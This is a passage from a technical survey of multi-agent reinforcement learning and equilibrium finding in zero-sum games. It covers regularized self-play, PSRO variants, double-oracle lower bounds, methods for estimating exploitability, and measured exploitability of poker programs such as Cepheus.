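| 4 | 0.379 | 0.391 | 0.041 |
| 5 | 0.387 | 0.407 | 0.030 |
| 6 | 0.398 | 0.409 | 0.017 |

The strategies spiral in towards 0.4. After six rounds at full weight, exploitability is about the same as with a weight of 0.1 and a uniform magnet, and it can keep falling.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *NashPG*, prove that this works in general for two-player zero-sum games, provided that the game has an equilibrium that gives every action some probability. Each round brings the strategies closer to the equilibrium by at least as much as they moved, with distance measured by a relative of KL, and the only points that a round leaves unchanged are equilibria. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) gives a related bound. If the magnet has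 exploitability $\epsilon$ and the regularization weight is $\eta$, the solution's exploitability is at most

$$\epsilon + \lVert R\rVert_\infty\sqrt{4\epsilon/\eta}$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_\infty$ reflects the size of the payoffs. Both exploitabilities here are the undivided sum. The useful case is $\epsilon=0$, where a magnet that is already an equilibrium causes no bias at any weight. Away from that case the bound is loose. For round 1 of the example it allows more than 3, and the actual sum is 0.195.

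These proofs assume that each round solves its regularized game exactly, but a neural network trained on sampled games does not do this. R-NaD, the DeepMind method for Stratego, uses a moving reference, but it usually lost to plain policy gradients in the comparison by Rudolph and colleagues. Yu and colleagues suspect that its unusual update rule is the cause. Their own method keeps the moving reference but uses a standard policy gradient update, and they report exploitability comparable to or lower than that of earlier methods in Leduc, Dark Hex and phantom tic-tac-toe. They do not claim that it is guaranteed to converge.

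Uniform references have a second problem in games where most actions are very bad. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) modifies rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the card game Goofspiel so that a player must walk across a grid to the square for its chosen move, and forfeits if time runs out. A strong entropy bonus rewards wandering, so the agent forfeits. By the time annealing has weakened the bonus enough for the agent to stop forfeiting, the bonus is too weak to make it mix between moves, and it settles near a single one.

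Their fix is a reference that trails behind the agent. After each update, the reference network's parameters move a small fraction $\tau$ of the way towards the current ones:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow (1-\tau)\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + \tau\,\theta$$

As the agent stops forfeiting, the reference does too, but it still pulls the agent towards its other past moves. In the grid version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs, this method converged within 2 million steps, while PPO with a linearly annealed entropy bonus made no progress for about 7 million. The method had little or no advantage in the ordinary versions of the three games, and all three underlying games are tiny.

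### PSRO can become more exploitable as it grows

PSRO has no entropy bonus to bias it, and with exact best responses it reaches an equilibrium, but its exploitability can rise before then. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-strategy game in which an extra round of training doubles exploitability. The following payoffs to the row player reproduce the paper's numbers.

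| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Both players start with only strategy 1. The best response is strategy 2, which wins 1, so exploitability is 1. PSRO adds strategy 2 and computes the equilibrium of the game restricted to strategies 1 and 2. Strategy 2 beats strategy 1, so both players now choose strategy 2 every time. But strategy 3 wins 2 against strategy 2, so exploitability rises to 2. Exploitability falls to 0 only when PSRO adds strategy 3.

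The restricted equilibrium protects a player only against strategies already in the population, but a best responder can use any strategy. McAleer and colleagues extend the example to nine strategies, where exploitability rises at every round except the last. Stopping PSRO early, which is unavoidable in a large game, may therefore produce an agent that is more exploitable than the initial one.

Anytime PSRO changes the question that each round answers. It looks for the mixture of a player's own population that does best against an unrestricted opponent. In the example, that mixture chooses strategy 1 two thirds of the time and strategy 2 one third of the time. Strategies 2 and 3 each win two thirds of a point against it, so exploitability falls from 1 to 0.67 instead of rising to 2. In the exact version, exploitability can never rise. If $\Pi^t$ is a player's population at round $t$, then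 $\Pi^{t+1}$ contains it, and so

$$\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{t}}\min_{\pi_2}u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)\;\le\;\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{t+1}}\min_{\pi_2}u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)$$

where the maximum runs over mixtures of the population. A player can always ignore the new strategy and play the old mixture.

In the same example, strategies 2 and 3 tie as best responses, but strategy 2 is already in the population. Adding it again makes no progress, so the exact method has to pick a best response that is new. McAleer and colleagues warn that this could be hard when reinforcement learning supplies the response.

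In a large game, nobody can compute the best mixture against every opponent. The deep learning version of Anytime PSRO instead trains one best response continuously and shifts the mixture against it as that response learns, which gives up the guarantee. With neural best responses in Leduc, it did about as well as PSRO and fluctuated less, and in 13-card Goofspiel it had lower approximate exploitability than PSRO. In a game with continuous actions, PSRO needed about 5 million games to get back down to the exploitability of its random starting point, while Anytime PSRO stayed below that level throughout. With tabular Q-learning in Leduc, both methods ended far above the exploitability that CFR would reach.

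### Deterministic populations and undertrained responses

Not getting worse is a weak guarantee, and Anytime PSRO still adds deterministic strategies one at a time. Consider a version of rock-paper-scissors with seven moves in a circle, where each move beats the one before it, loses to the one after it and ties with the rest. The only equilibrium plays all seven equally often, so no population can support it until it contains all seven. (McAleer and colleagues use six moves in their Self-Play PSRO paper, but with an even number there is also an equilibrium that uses every second move.)

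Self-Play PSRO avoids this by also adding a new randomizing strategy in each round, but most of the gain came early. The new strategy changes while the algorithm is still choosing the mixture, which makes a good mixture harder to find. McAleer and colleagues report that the method tends to level off at a higher exploitability than Anytime PSRO. They switch to Anytime PSRO after some rounds but have no principled rule for when to switch. When they ran the self-play step without the Anytime mixture, each new strategy faced a fixed opponent and came out close to deterministic, and performance was much worse.

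The player also draws a single strategy for the whole game, so it may need an enormous number of complete strategies to mix independently at many separate decisions. McAleer and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this number can be exponential in the worst case. A variant called XDO avoids this by mixing at each decision.

All the convergence guarantees for PSRO also assume exact best responses. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026), a recent variant that chooses more carefully which strategies to add, keeps the same assumption. Reinforcement learning finds only approximate best responses. If the learner always falls 0.05 short of a true best response, PSRO may find nothing that beats its current mixture, even though a perfect opponent would win 0.05 a game against it. A half-trained version of the right counter-strategy may also score so badly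 that the restricted equilibrium gives it no weight, so the weakness remains.

Karthikeyan and Pant (2025) argue in *DiffFP* that a limited budget forces researchers to cut each response's training short and fill the population with undertrained policies, but they didn't measure the effect. Rudolph and colleagues found that training each response longer made PSRO worse. That doesn't show that undertrained responses are harmless, because at five or more moves per game, their budget allowed only about a dozen responses at the longest training length.

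### Games that defeat the double oracle

The number of rounds can be a problem even if every best response is exact and takes no compute. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) constructs games with short descriptions on which the double oracle algorithm, the exact form of PSRO, needs an exponential number of rounds.

Their main construction is a game in which both players choose a whole number from 0 to $n-1$ at the same time. The bigger number scores 1, or 2 if it is bigger by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose $n-1$. If the largest number in either population is $M$, a number above $M+1$ beats everything in the opponent's mixture but never earns the bonus for winning by one. The best response is therefore at most $M+1$, so the largest number in play grows by at most one per round.

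This game has a compact description if $n=2^k$ and the players announce their numbers one binary digit at a time, without seeing each other's digits. To score it, a referee only has to remember whether the numbers so far are equal, might still end up one apart, or are already further apart, which takes a few states per digit. With $k=20$ there are about a million numbers but only some tens of states. If each player starts at a random number, the higher of the two is on average two thirds of the way up, so the algorithm needs about 350,000 rounds to reach the top. At every round before that, a best response still gains a large fixed amount, so stopping early doesn't help.

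The result depends on ties more in some types of game than in others. In each row of this table, the algorithm needs a number of rounds exponential in $k$.

| Game | Starting strategies | Ties between restricted equilibria | Ties between best responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigger number, digits hidden | random | none arise | none arise |
| Bigger number without the bonus, digits visible | random | none arise | worst case |
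| Tree-shaped, not zero-sum | worst case | worst case | any |
| Tree-shaped, zero-sum, fully visible | worst case | worst case | worst case |

The exponential result in the second row is a worst case. Without the bonus for winning by one, every number above $M$ is an equally good response to $M$, and the result holds only if the algorithm picks $M+1$ each time. If it picked at random among the larger numbers, it would get most of the way to the top in a few rounds, and with a million numbers it would typically finish in fewer than twenty.

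The last row is closest to poker, which is also zero-sum and has positions that form a tree. Its proof assumes an unlucky start and unlucky choices at every tie, including choices of "best responses" that gain nothing. Zhang and Sandholm point out that this result, unlike the others, no longer holds if the algorithm is barred from adding strategies with no gain. Whether the algorithm can fail on a zero-sum tree game without such bad luck is an open question.

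The bounds rule out a general guarantee that the double oracle finishes quickly, but we can infer little from them about typical games. Zhang and Sandholm write that the algorithm tends to converge very fast in practice, needing tens or hundreds of rounds for strong play even in games too large to enumerate. Strong play can still be exploitable, though, and in games that large nobody can calculate exactly how exploitable the agents are. For variants that mix at each decision, such as XDO, the number of rounds is guaranteed to grow only polynomially with the size of the game, but that guarantee is of little use in a game as large as no-limit hold'em.

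### Situations that training rarely reaches

In self-play, a learning algorithm improves only in the positions its games reach, so a best responder can exploit the agent by steering the game into positions that both copies avoid. Exact solvers don't have this problem because they cover the whole game on every pass.

*Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (Lanier, Monette and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for measuring how much poor exploration harms training. The EMAgnet experiments use its grid-walking games. In these versions of Kuhn poker and four-card Goofspiel, a player makes each decision by walking to the square for the chosen action, 10 or 20 steps away, and the time limit allows no wasted step. A player who misses the square forfeits, which is worse than any ordinary loss. The players can't see each other on the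 grid, so the researchers can convert a trained agent's walking into probabilities for the original game's actions and compute exploitability exactly.

A player who moves at random is unlikely to reach a distant square. There are five moves (four directions and staying put), and at most two of them bring the player closer to a given square. Ten random moves therefore reach a square 10 steps away at most once in about 9,500 attempts, and 20 random moves reach one 20 steps away at most once in about 90 million. The training budget was 16 million steps, enough for only 800,000 walks of 20 steps.

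The method, data-augmented game starts, begins some training games in the middle, from positions that a competent player has reached. The positions come from 1,000 recorded matches per game by a scripted player that walks perfectly but chooses among the original game's actions at random. The agent starts from these positions, some of which are a step or two from a square, but doesn't copy the scripted player's moves.

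When the walks were removed and only the forfeit action remained, ordinary self-play and the new method reached similarly low exploitability in both games. The gap between them appeared as the walks got longer. In Goofspiel with 10-step walks, ordinary self-play stalled at an exploitability of roughly 4 to 6, and with 20-step walks it stayed near 6, which the researchers describe as no meaningful learning. The new method reached substantially lower values on the same budget and was still improving with 20-step walks. In Goofspiel, starting every game from recorded positions worked better than starting half of them that way, probably because an agent that always forfeits learns nothing from the normal starting position.

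Starting games in the middle can also change the equilibrium, because it changes what a player should believe about hidden information. Lanier and colleagues demonstrate this with a game in which player 1 picks A or B, and then player 2 picks A or B without seeing the first choice. The payoffs to player 1 are:

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: A | −1 | 1 |
| Player 1: B | 1 | −10 |

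At equilibrium, both players choose A with probability 11/13. Player 1 rarely chooses B because it can lose 10. But the recorded matches come from a player who picks at random, so player 1 has already chosen B in half the games that start at player 2's turn. B is much better for player 2 against that opponent.

If every training game starts from a recorded position, half of them start at the beginning and half at player 2's turn. Player 2 can't tell the two kinds of game apart, and B is the better choice even if player 1 always picks A in the games that start at the beginning. In the altered game's equilibrium, player 1 always chooses A and player 2 always chooses B. Those strategies have an exploitability of 1 in the original game. In the experiment, exploitability settled above 0.7, while ordinary self-play got close to zero.

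The fix is to start only some games from recorded positions and tell the agent which kind of game it is in. The agent can then learn a separate strategy for each kind, and at an equilibrium of the combined game, the strategy for normal starts is provably an equilibrium of the original game. With half the games starting normally and this flag added, the agent kept most of the exploration benefit and avoided most of the bias. Kuhn poker and Goofspiel showed little bias even without normal starts, so the problem may be mild in many games, but an agent's designers could not tell whether it was from the training score.

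These tests favor the method in one respect, because a scripted player who picks at random among a few actions covers every option in Kuhn poker within a few dozen matches. Human records of a game like StarCraft cover what humans tend to do, so starting positions drawn from them would not include an exploit that no human has tried.

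## How is exploitability estimated in games too large to search?

In games as large as no-limit hold'em or Go, researchers build an opponent to exploit a particular agent, have the two play thousands of games, and report how much the opponent wins. Apart from sampling error, this score is a lower bound on exploitability. It may be close to the true value or so far below it that it is useless, and nobody can tell which from the score alone.

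### A fixed opponent becomes part of the game

Building an exploiter is easier than training a good all-round player, because the agent under test doesn't change. Its choices are random events with fixed probabilities, like the deal of the cards, so the exploiter faces a single-player problem that standard reinforcement learning can handle. Training can't cycle the way self-play does, because the opponent isn't learning.

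The exploiter has to play both seats. Write $e_1$ and $e_2$ for the exploiters in the two seats and $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ for the agent's strategies. Then

$$\tfrac12\big[u_1(e_1,\pi_2)+u_2(\pi_1,e_2)\big]\;\le\;\text{exploitability}(\pi)$$

The left side is the approximate exploitability. A score from one seat can be misleading because the game may favor that seat. In phantom tic-tac-toe, perfect play earns the first player about 0.667 per game, so an exploiter that averages 0.5 when moving first hasn't found a weakness.

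### Local best response

Poker researchers had a method of this kind that needs no training. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced local best response, an exploiter that looks only one action ahead. It can test any program that will give its action probabilities for every hand it might hold. It works like this:

1. Keep a probability for each of the 1,326 two-card hands that the opponent might hold. At the start, all hands that don't conflict with the exploiter's own cards are equally likely.
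2. After each action by the opponent, multiply each hand's probability by the chance that the opponent would take that action with that hand, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, and it is exact because the exploiter has the opponent's real strategy.
3. On the exploiter's turn, deal out every possible set of remaining shared cards and compute the chance of winning at showdown.
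4. Estimate what each action is worth, assuming that the opponent may fold straight away but that otherwise both players check or call until the end.
5. Take the action with the highest value, or fold if none is worth more than zero.

Let $P$ be the pot, $c$ the amount needed to call, and $w$ the chance of winning. For a raise of $a$, let $f$ be the probability that the opponent folds and $w'$ the chance of winning against the hands that don't fold. Then

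$$U(\text{call}) = wP-(1-w)c$$

$$U(\text{raise } a) = fP+(1-f)\big[w'(P+a)-(1-w')(c+a)\big]$$

For example, suppose the pot is 10 big blinds in the last round, and the opponent's hand is equally likely to be strong, medium or weak. The opponent bets 10 with every strong hand, every weak hand and half of its medium hands. Given that it bets, its hand is strong with probability 0.4, medium with probability 0.2 and weak with probability 0.4. If the exploiter's cards beat only the weak hands, $w=0.4$, and calling is worth 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10 = 2. Suppose the opponent would fold its medium and weak hands to a raise of 10 more, and call with its strong ones. Then $f=0.6$, $w'=0$, and raising is worth 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 20 = 4. The exploiter therefore raises as a bluff, because the opponent folds too many of the hands it bets.

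Local best response plays only legal poker, so it can't win more on average than a true best response. It is slow because, for every bet it considers, it needs the opponent's response with each pair of cards the opponent could hold. With $n$ bet sizes, playing a hand takes up to $1{,}326n+1$ times as much computation as usual. The multiple is only about $n+1$ for programs that solve the end of the hand for all possible cards at once. In Lisý and Bowling's experiments, a batch of 1,000 hands took up to eight hours with 56 bet sizes.

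Looking one action ahead can miss potential winnings, as it does against a player who always calls. The best reply to that player is to check until all the shared cards are out and then bet everything if the hand is more likely to win than lose. That happens half the time, and the bettor wins three quarters of those bets, for an average profit of ½ × (¾ − ¼) = ¼ of the stack. With stacks of 200 big blinds, this is 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response won only 34 because it bets everything as soon as it is ahead, and some hands that are ahead early lose by the end. When Lisý and Bowling made it check and call through the first two rounds, it won 49.

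Local best response can score higher when it has fewer actions to choose from, which can't happen with a true best response because it can ignore extra actions. Timbers and colleagues found that local best response scored higher with only fold and call than with two bet sizes added. Researchers therefore have to try several sets of allowed actions and keep the highest score, which is valid because each score is a lower bound on the agent's exploitability.

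### One poker bot, several answers

Poker programs of the time shrank the game before solving it, usually by grouping similar hands and allowing only a few bet sizes. Lisý and Bowling tested a large bot that kept every hand distinct but used just four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, and bet everything. The stacks were 100 big blinds. The table gives each opponent's winnings against this bot in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/h). A player who folded every hand would lose 750 mbb/h.

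| Opponent | Winnings (mbb/h) |
|---|---|
| Local best response, fold and call only | −424 |
| Local best response, the bot's four actions in the last two rounds | −536 |
| Exact best response within the bot's four actions | 90 |
| Local best response, 56 bet sizes in all rounds | 1,607 |
| Local best response, 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds | 2,403 |

The second and third rows understate how exploitable the bot is. The second row alone could make the bot look unbeatable. The third, an exact calculation, makes it look nearly perfect, with losses about an eighth of what it would lose by folding every hand. But that calculation covers only opponents who stick to the same four actions, so it too is a lower bound for the real game. Once the exploiter could bet other amounts, the bot lost more than three times as much as it would have by folding every hand. The 95% margin of error on the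 last row is 87, so the bot's exploitability is above 2,316 with 97.5% confidence.

The weakness arose because the bot treated each unfamiliar bet as the most similar of its own options. If a bot treats a bet of three times the pot as a pot-sized bet, it will call with hands strong enough to call the smaller bet but not the larger one. Randomizing between similar interpretations helped only a little, and the bot still lost 1,981 ± 224. The exploiter didn't need all 56 bet sizes. It still won 1,849 using only the minimum bet, bets of two, four and eight times the pot, and the all-in bet.

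A solver's low exploitability in a simplified game is little evidence of low exploitability in the full game. Local best response isn't a reliable check either, because it lost 536 in a setting where a better opponent would have won 90.

### Approximate best response

Local best response also depends on knowledge of poker, because it assumes checking and calling to the end, which has no equivalent in most other games. Timbers and colleagues replaced the one-step look-ahead and this assumption with tree search and a neural network, and called the method approximate best response.

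At each decision, the program calculates the exact probabilities of the opponent's hidden cards, as local best response does. It then runs several hundred simulations (800 in the small games). Each simulation draws hidden cards from those probabilities and plays forward, using the opponent's real policy to set the odds of the opponent's actions. It stops when the game ends or when it reaches a position the search hasn't visited, where the network estimates the result. The search sends more simulations towards actions that have scored well, and the number of visits to each action determines the move. Training then adjusts the network to predict both the results of games and the search's choices, so later searches start from better guesses.

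The search has to combine its results over all the hidden cards it draws. If it used the actual deal, it would find replies that depend on seeing the opponent's cards, and its score would no longer be a lower bound on exploitability. The method also has to keep a probability in memory for every form the hidden information can take, which rules out games with too many of them.

In small games, Timbers and colleagues could compare their estimates with exact NashConv, which is twice the exploitability. They tested the method against a player that picks actions at random and against an agent trained for 100,000 games with A2C, a simple policy gradient method.

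| Game | Agent tested | Exact NashConv | Found by the exploiter | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | Random | 4.74 | 4.07 | 86% |
| Leduc poker | A2C | 4.78 | 4.46 | 93% |
| Liar's Dice | Random | 1.56 | 1.47 | 94% |
| Liar's Dice | A2C | 1.58 | 1.53 | 97% |

When the exploiter used a table instead of a network, it found more than 99% of the random player's exploitability in Leduc and 97% in Liar's Dice. The network therefore caused most of the shortfall in Leduc.

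These results are good, but the opponents were very weak. The A2C agents were slightly more exploitable than random play in both games. For a strong agent, the important figure is the amount of exploitability the exploiter missed, which was 0.32 for the A2C agent in Leduc. An exploiter that missed the same amount against an agent with a NashConv of 0.3 would find nothing. The amount missed might shrink as the agent improves, but it might not, because an exploiter that rarely wins has less to learn from.

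Approximate best response did clearly worse against a poker player who always calls. The next table covers three fixed strategies in two-player hold'em for which the researchers could work out NashConv analytically, in big blinds per hand.

| Strategy tested | Exact NashConv | Approximate best response | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1.50 | 100% | 100% |
| Always call | 2.33 | 69% | 99% |
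| Random | 8.80 | 99% | 65% |

Local best response finds a nearly optimal reply to an opponent that always calls, because it correctly assumes that the opponent will call to the end. It does badly against random play, where the best reply requires planning several steps ahead. Neither method is better in general, so testers should run both.

(The paper describes this test in two ways. The caption says limit hold'em, and the text says no-limit hold'em with four actions. The numbers fit limit hold'em much better. In no-limit, an always-call player loses a quarter of the stack per hand, so a NashConv of 2.33 would mean stacks of fewer than five big blinds.)

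Playing a near-perfect strategy against an agent can underestimate its exploitability, so it can't replace training an exploiter. In Leduc, a strategy from CFR+, a version of CFR, won 0.72 per hand from the A2C agent, about 30% of what a best response would win. In Liar's Dice, it won 87% of what a best response would.

Learned exploiters also take a lot of computation. In Leduc, computing an exact best response takes 30 microseconds, while approximate best response takes 150 seconds, about 5 million times as long. Timbers and colleagues conclude that there is no strong reason to use the approximate method where the exact calculation is feasible. In chess and Go, where the exact calculation isn't feasible, their runs against AlphaZero used 68 specialized processors for a day.

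### Negative exploitability in Atari games

Estimates of exploitability can be negative, even though true exploitability can't. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies* (2022), Ding, Su and colleagues trained agents on five two-player Atari games and a simple volleyball game. Their method, Nash DQN, learns a value for each pair of moves the two players might make and plays the equilibrium of that table of values. To test an agent, they froze it and trained a new exploiter against it from scratch for 10,000 games with DQN, a standard method for learning the value of each action. They report the exploiter's best smoothed score.

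| Game | Naive self-play | PSRO | Nash DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 68.89 | 85.20 | −74.57 |
| Double Dunk | 5.75 | 6.95 | −0.25 |
| Pong | 4.84 | 5.02 | −1.72 |
| Tennis | 4.35 | 3.48 | −0.35 |
| Surround | 1.64 | 1.71 | 1.03 |
| Slime Volleyball | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.20 |

Ding and colleagues treat all six games as symmetric, so the value of each is zero. An exploiter that copied the agent would average zero, and a best response does at least as well as a copy. In Boxing, the exploiter scored about 75 points a game less than a copy would have. Ding and colleagues take the non-positive scores to mean that the agents can't be exploited, but the experiment shows only that a beginner trained for 10,000 games still loses to them. An agent that beats all beginners would get the same result even if a competent boxer could easily find a flaw in it.

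The positive scores are stronger evidence, because each comes from an opponent that won. In Boxing, naive self-play sometimes produced an agent that hid in a corner and avoided contact. That might work against a player that never learned to chase it, but the exploiter learned to reach the corner and won heavily. The table therefore supports the claim that the older methods left large weaknesses, but not that Nash DQN left none.

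Ding and colleagues trained exploiters for 50,000 games against some of the agents with the lowest scores. The Nash DQN agents remained hard to exploit in most of the games, but not in Double Dunk, where they had scored −0.25 in the shorter test. The main table shows only the best models for each method, and choosing agents by their low scores favors those whose exploiters happened to fail.

The same researchers ran a more useful check in two small, randomly generated games whose equilibrium they could calculate. Against a perfect opponent, a best response should earn exactly the value of its seat, which was 0.29 in the smaller game and 0.13 in the larger. The DQN exploiter earned 0.26 and 0.04. Each score is an average over 1,000 games and is uncertain by 0.03 or 0.04. Even so, the exploiter seems to have missed most of what was available in the larger game. A shortfall of that size doesn't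 matter when an agent is losing by 1 or 2 points per game, but it would hide a weakness worth 0.05.

Starting the exploiter from something better than random play would help. Timbers and colleagues suggest first training the exploiter's network to predict the results of the agent's games against itself. In a symmetric game, the exploiter could also start as a copy of the agent. It would then begin with an average score near zero, and any improvement would be evidence of a weakness.

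### A fixed budget and the worst of ten

More recent work deals with part of the problem by reporting the exploiter's budget and checking for failed searches. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) presents a method that learns a model of a game from real play and then trains agents partly on games simulated by that model. Its two largest tests are 13-card Goofspiel, in which players bid cards in secret for a series of prizes, and Battleship on a five-by-five board. Both games are too large to calculate exploitability exactly.

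Ten PPO exploiters, differing only in random seed, train in each seat against a frozen copy of each trained agent. Each exploiter gets 3,000 updates, a tenth as many as the most-trained agents received, because learning to beat a fixed opponent is easier than finding an equilibrium. The exploiters use no entropy bonus, since a best response doesn't need to randomize. Each plays 100,000 evaluation games. The highest score among the ten is the estimate for that seat, and the sum over the two seats is the approximate NashConv.

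Taking the highest score among the ten exploiters gives the tightest bound the budget allows, but it biases the estimate slightly upward because the best-scoring exploiter was probably a little lucky. With payoffs between −1 and 1, the average of 100,000 games has a standard error of at most about 0.003, so luck could add only about 0.01 over the two seats.

For the most-trained agents, the table compares this estimate with the average over the ten exploiters. Each figure is averaged over ten training runs of the agent.

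| Agent's training method | Goofspiel, best exploiter | Goofspiel, average exploiter | Battleship, best exploiter | Battleship, average exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.732 | 0.684 | 1.022 | 0.831 |
| MMD with learned model | 0.763 | 0.708 | 0.817 | 0.612 |
| R-NaD | 0.356 | 0.279 | 1.155 | 0.937 |
| R-NaD with replayed games | 0.499 | 0.434 | 1.223 | 1.007 |
| R-NaD with learned model | 0.168 | 0.093 | 1.169 | 0.912 |

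In Goofspiel, the best exploiter scored 0.05 to 0.08 more than the average one for every method. The difference is minor for MMD, but it nearly doubles the estimate for R-NaD with a learned model, from 0.093 to 0.168. The number of exploiters therefore matters most for the least exploitable agents. The choice of ten exploiters is arbitrary, and an eleventh might have scored higher.

The protocol includes a test for failed searches. Suppose player 1 averages $v$ when the agent plays itself. An exploiter in the first seat could get $v$ by copying the agent, and one in the second seat could get $-v$. If an exploiter scores less than that, its training has fallen short, and Holeček and Lisý mark the result. None of the figures based on the best exploiter is marked. One of the averages is marked, the 0.093 for R-NaD with a learned model, because the search fell short on two of the ten trained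 agents. By the same rule, four of the six Nash DQN scores in the Atari table would be marked.

A result without a mark can still be far too low, because the test only catches exploiters that do worse than a copy of the agent. An exploiter can do slightly better than a copy and still miss a much larger weakness.

Holeček and Lisý say that their figures are comparable only between methods tested with the same budget, and not with exact NashConv. Even with equal budgets, the ranking may differ from a ranking by exploitability. Suppose PPO quickly finds a small weakness in one agent but needs 30,000 updates to find a large weakness in another. At 3,000 updates, the second agent would look better although it is more exploitable. The comparison is still useful because it measures how easily a particular kind of learner finds a weakness.

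Holeček and Lisý also played their agents against each other in 13-card Goofspiel. The agents trained with a learned model did no better in these matches than those trained without one, although exploiters won much less from R-NaD with a learned model than from R-NaD without it. The researchers trust the exploiter results more, because a match measures strength against only one opponent.

### What a report of exploitability should state

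Readers can judge an estimate only if the report includes the following:

- The formula and the units. Martin and Sandholm (2023), in *ApproxED*, a paper on training agents directly against learned best responses, leave out the division by two.
- The exact agent that the exploiter faced, including any search it does during play. In the AlphaZero tests by Timbers and colleagues, the exploiter planned against the bare network and then played the full program with search.
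- The exploiter's access to the agent and its permitted actions. Local best response and approximate best response need the agent's probabilities for every possible hidden hand, while a PPO or DQN exploiter only needs to play games. As the full-card poker bot showed, the list of permitted bets can matter more than anything else.
- The training budget for each exploiter, the number of exploiters, and the rule for combining their scores. A learning curve helps, because a score that was still rising when training stopped is probably well below the true value.
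- The agent's score against itself in each seat, so that readers can spot a failed search.
- The sampling error of the evaluation games, separately from the variation between training runs. Holeček and Lisý's intervals cover ten trainings of the agent. They show how much the agents differ, but not how far each estimate lies below the truth. Replaying the best exploiter in a new set of games would remove the bias from picking the luckiest.
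- The same exploiter's score against agents of known exploitability, including one close to an equilibrium. An exploiter that wins 99% of the available amount from a random player may still miss a small weakness in a strong one.

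## How exploitable are the best poker programs?

Most of the strongest poker programs come from equilibrium solvers such as CFR, not from leagues of agents trained against one another. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) does train its agent partly in a league, but tests it on the toy games Kuhn poker and Leduc. Poker programs matter here because no other large game has such a long record of measured exploitability. The record covers limit hold'em, where exploitability can be calculated exactly, and no-limit hold'em, where it can't.

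Figures below are in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/h). For scale, a player who folds every hand loses 750, and human professionals aim to win at least 50 from their opponents.

### The exact calculation in limit hold'em

Two-player limit hold'em has about 10¹⁸ game states. An ordinary best-response calculation visits each one, which would take ten years at three billion states a second. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, cut this to about a day without approximating anything. They made four changes:

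1. The calculation follows only what both players can see, namely the bets and the shared cards, and handles all 1,326 possible private hands together at each point. It therefore looks up the tested program's strategy once, not once for every hand the best responder might hold. The researchers estimate that this made it about 110 times faster.
2. At showdown, the calculation sorts the hands by strength. One pass through the sorted list then gives the total probability of weaker and stronger opposing hands for every hand, with a correction for hands that share a card. This is 7.7 times faster than comparing every pair.
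3. Deals that differ only in which suit is which count as one deal, provided that the tested program also treats them alike. This makes the tree 21.5 times smaller.
4. After the first betting round, the game splits into 24,570 independent pieces that take about 4.5 minutes each. That adds up to 76 processor-days, or just over a day on 72 processors.

Johanson and colleagues used this tool to measure the exploitability of seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The table also shows how each program did against Rockhopper, the top-ranked program.

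| Program | Result against Rockhopper (mbb/h) | Exploitability (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (instant runoff version) | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean (bankroll version) | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
| GS6 | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

All seven programs were much less exploitable than simple strategies. A player who always calls is exploitable for 1,163 mbb/h, and one who always raises for 3,698 mbb/h. But the match results were a poor guide to how exploitable the programs were. Rockhopper narrowly beat Hyperborean but was more than twice as exploitable as either version of it. PULPO lost to Rockhopper by only 9 mbb/h, although a best responder would have beaten PULPO by 399 mbb/h. PULPO always plays the same action in the same situation, which makes it easier to exploit but helps it against weak opponents.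 It won the part of the competition that rewarded total winnings.

All the programs except PULPO tried to approximate an equilibrium. Researchers in this period usually did this by solving an abstract game, a smaller version of poker that groups similar hands (card abstraction). Earlier work on a toy poker game had found that finer groups can make a program more exploitable, so it was unclear whether the competition's increasingly large abstract games were reducing exploitability. Johanson and colleagues tested four ways of grouping hands in limit hold'em and found that exploitability fell steadily as the groups got finer, with diminishing returns.

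As CFR ran longer, exploitability in the real game fell quickly and then slowly rose, even though exploitability in the abstract game kept falling. Johanson and colleagues call this a form of overfitting. The solver refines its strategy against an opponent who also can't tell the grouped hands apart, but a real opponent can. They also found that giving the winner of each hand an imaginary 4% bonus during solving lowered exploitability from 267 to 261, perhaps because the change hid some of the errors caused by the grouping.

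### Cepheus

In 2015, researchers at the University of Alberta announced that their program Cepheus had essentially solved two-player limit hold'em. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes how they did this without first reducing the game to a smaller abstract one. After deals that differ only by suit are merged, the game has 1.38 × 10¹³ information sets, about a thousand times as many as any game of this kind solved before. The researchers compressed the solver's numbers from 262 terabytes to 10.9 terabytes and stored them on the disks of 200 machines. The solver, CFR+, made 1,579 passes over the whole game in 68.5 days, using 900 CPU-years.

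Cepheus's exploitability is 0.986 mbb/h, computed with the 2011 method. CFR's standard guarantee covers the average of the strategies from all passes, but Bowling and colleagues discarded the average because they found it more exploitable than the latest strategy.

They also measured older programs, mostly from their own university, and played each one against Cepheus for a million deals, with every deal played from both seats.

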